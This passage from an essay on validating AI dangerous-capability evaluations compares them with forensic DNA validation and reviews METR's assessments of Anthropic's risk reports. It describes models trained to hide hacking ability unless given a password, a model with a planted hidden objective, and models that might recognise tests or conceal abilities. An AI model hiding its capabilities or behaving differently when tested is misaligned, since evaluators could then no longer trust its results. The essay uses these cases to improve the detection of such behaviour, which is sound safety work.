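Butler and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the testing needed. If a method works on samples harder than the case at hand, there is reason to expect it to work on easier ones. Similarly, a procedure that detects hacking ability with a small token budget will probably also detect it with a large one. This reasoning is less safe for scaffolds, since one that works well with one model can work badly with another.

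The number of tests is a poor measure of coverage. PROVEDIt contains 24,692 DNA profiles, but 19,532 of them come from a single person. Similarly, a million attempts at short tasks would not show whether a procedure works on attacks that take a day.

The next and most important step is to *test the evaluators on models with known abilities*. A separate team would prepare some models that have a given ability and some that don't. For instance, the team could train a model to fail certain hacking tasks it can solve unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators would not know which models had the ability or what the password was.

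Even a perfect result would support only a limited conclusion. Suppose the evaluators find the ability in all 20 models that have it. Since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05, a true detection rate as low as 86% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. At that rate, the evaluators would miss 14% of capable models. If they never raise false alarms, the LR for a new model in which they find nothing is

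0.14 / 1 ≈ 1/7

If the odds that the model had the ability were even beforehand, they would now be 1 to 7. Finding the ability in 59 out of 59 models would raise the lower limit to 95% and strengthen the LR to 1/20. To claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of a missed ability, a developer would need far more evidence than either test provides.

Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. The experiment also used a planted objective rather than a planted ability.

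A model that researchers trained to hide a skill may behave differently from one that learned to do so by itself, so a procedure that detects planted skills could miss a skill hidden without such training. The reviewers should therefore also include ordinary models whose abilities other evidence has already established. If a model has broken into several real test networks, for example, a procedure that finds no hacking ability in it has failed.

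After that, the reviewers would *compare institutes on identical models*. Each institute would test the models with its own procedure, then with a shared one. If the results differ in the first round but not the second, the procedures caused the disagreement. Institutes should be able to answer "cannot tell", but the reviewers should count those answers separately. Otherwise, an institute could avoid all errors by never reaching a conclusion.

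Agreement between institutes is most valuable if they don't make the same mistakes. If two institutes each miss 10% of abilities independently, both will miss the same ability 1% of the time. If they use the same scaffold, and it blocks a tool the model needs, that figure could be close to 10%.

A second study also guards against a lucky first result. PCAST found only one properly designed study of whether examiners can match ammunition to a specific gun. It concluded that this method did not yet meet its standard, because scientists should be able to reproduce a result before courts rely on it.

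The reviewers would then *publish the data for every attempt*, as far as safety allows, and *state the limits of use*. PCAST's limits for DNA mixtures are a good example to follow because an analyst can check whether a sample falls within them. For the invented hacking procedure, the reviewers might conclude that it works for networks of up to 50 computers without active defenders, if the model is given at least 50 million tokens. A developer could not then cite the procedure as evidence that a model can't attack larger networks, though the claim might still be true.

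### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has probably come closest to reviewing a developer's safety evidence in this way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. Misaligned models have harmful aims or behaviour that the company did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

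Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private access therefore improved the review, which counts against NIST's refusal. But readers have to take METR's word for what the examples showed, which is the problem NIST wanted to avoid. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither.

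In November, METR published two further documents based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This partial disagreement is some evidence that METR can be independent of a company that gives it access.

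The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent redaction because readers know where the public argument is incomplete. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

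All these reviews judge the risk from particular models at one company. A foundational review would instead measure how often a method gives the right answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR was the only evaluator, so the exercise could not measure how much evaluators disagree about the same model.

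Studies of benchmarks supply other parts of a foundational review, including Dan and colleagues' check for faulty tasks, Hardy and colleagues' work on scaffolds, and Chouldechova and colleagues' work on safety tests. In a broader 2025 review, Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. These studies can show that a benchmark is faulty or imprecise, but a benchmark could pass all of these checks and still miss a dangerous ability that a model is hiding.

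### Secrecy, cost and speed

Some evaluations contain information that nobody should publish, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Publishing any test also lets developers train on it. NIST's rule that foundational evidence must be public would therefore exclude some of the most important AI evaluations. DNA laboratories have a milder version of this problem because genetic profiles are private, but they can use samples from people who agree to share them.

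Evaluators can still publish a lot about a dangerous test. The settings, the difficulty of each task, the results of each attempt and the judge's error rates rarely help an attacker, though a result can be sensitive if it reveals which attacks work. Evaluators could also run the same procedure on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and publish those in full. Several independent institutes should examine the withheld material and publish any disagreements. Readers would still have to trust these institutes, but they would no longer depend on a single reviewer chosen by the developer.

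This argument applies to dangerous information and much less to commercial secrets. Anthropic said it made its redactions in November because of the risk of accelerating other developers, which combines a safety concern with a commercial interest. An outside reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

The cost depends mostly on the price of an attempt. Suppose a review uses 59 models with an ability and 59 without it, and makes ten attempts with each. At $100 per attempt, this costs $118,000 for one institute and $590,000 for five, excluding staff and model preparation. Making all 118 models by modifying one base model would be cheaper, but they would resemble each other, so the result might not apply to other models.

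Few benchmarks justify that expense, so a government or developer should reserve it for methods that support major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The institutes could share the test models and their results, as Butler and colleagues suggest DNA laboratories could save money by sharing validation data. The US government paid for PROVEDIt, and researchers around the world have since used it to test programs that didn't exist when the project began.

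Speed is the hardest problem. NIST took three and a half years to get from its draft to the final report, which it concedes may not be fully up to date. AI evaluators work to much shorter deadlines. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It published its summary on September 1. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared seven weeks later and dealt with earlier models.

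A review of a method can stay useful for longer than a review of a model, but not indefinitely. A stronger model might recognise a test that its predecessors did not, or hide an ability in a new way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the first possibility among its limitations. The reviewers would therefore have to prepare new test models from each generation and repeat at least the central experiment. PCAST similarly recommended that NIST evaluate forensic methods continually and report every year, according to the White House's summary (2016).

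Until reviewers have repeated the experiment, evaluators should treat a new generation of models as outside the tested range. They could still use the method, but a failure would deserve much less weight than it did for the models in the original review.
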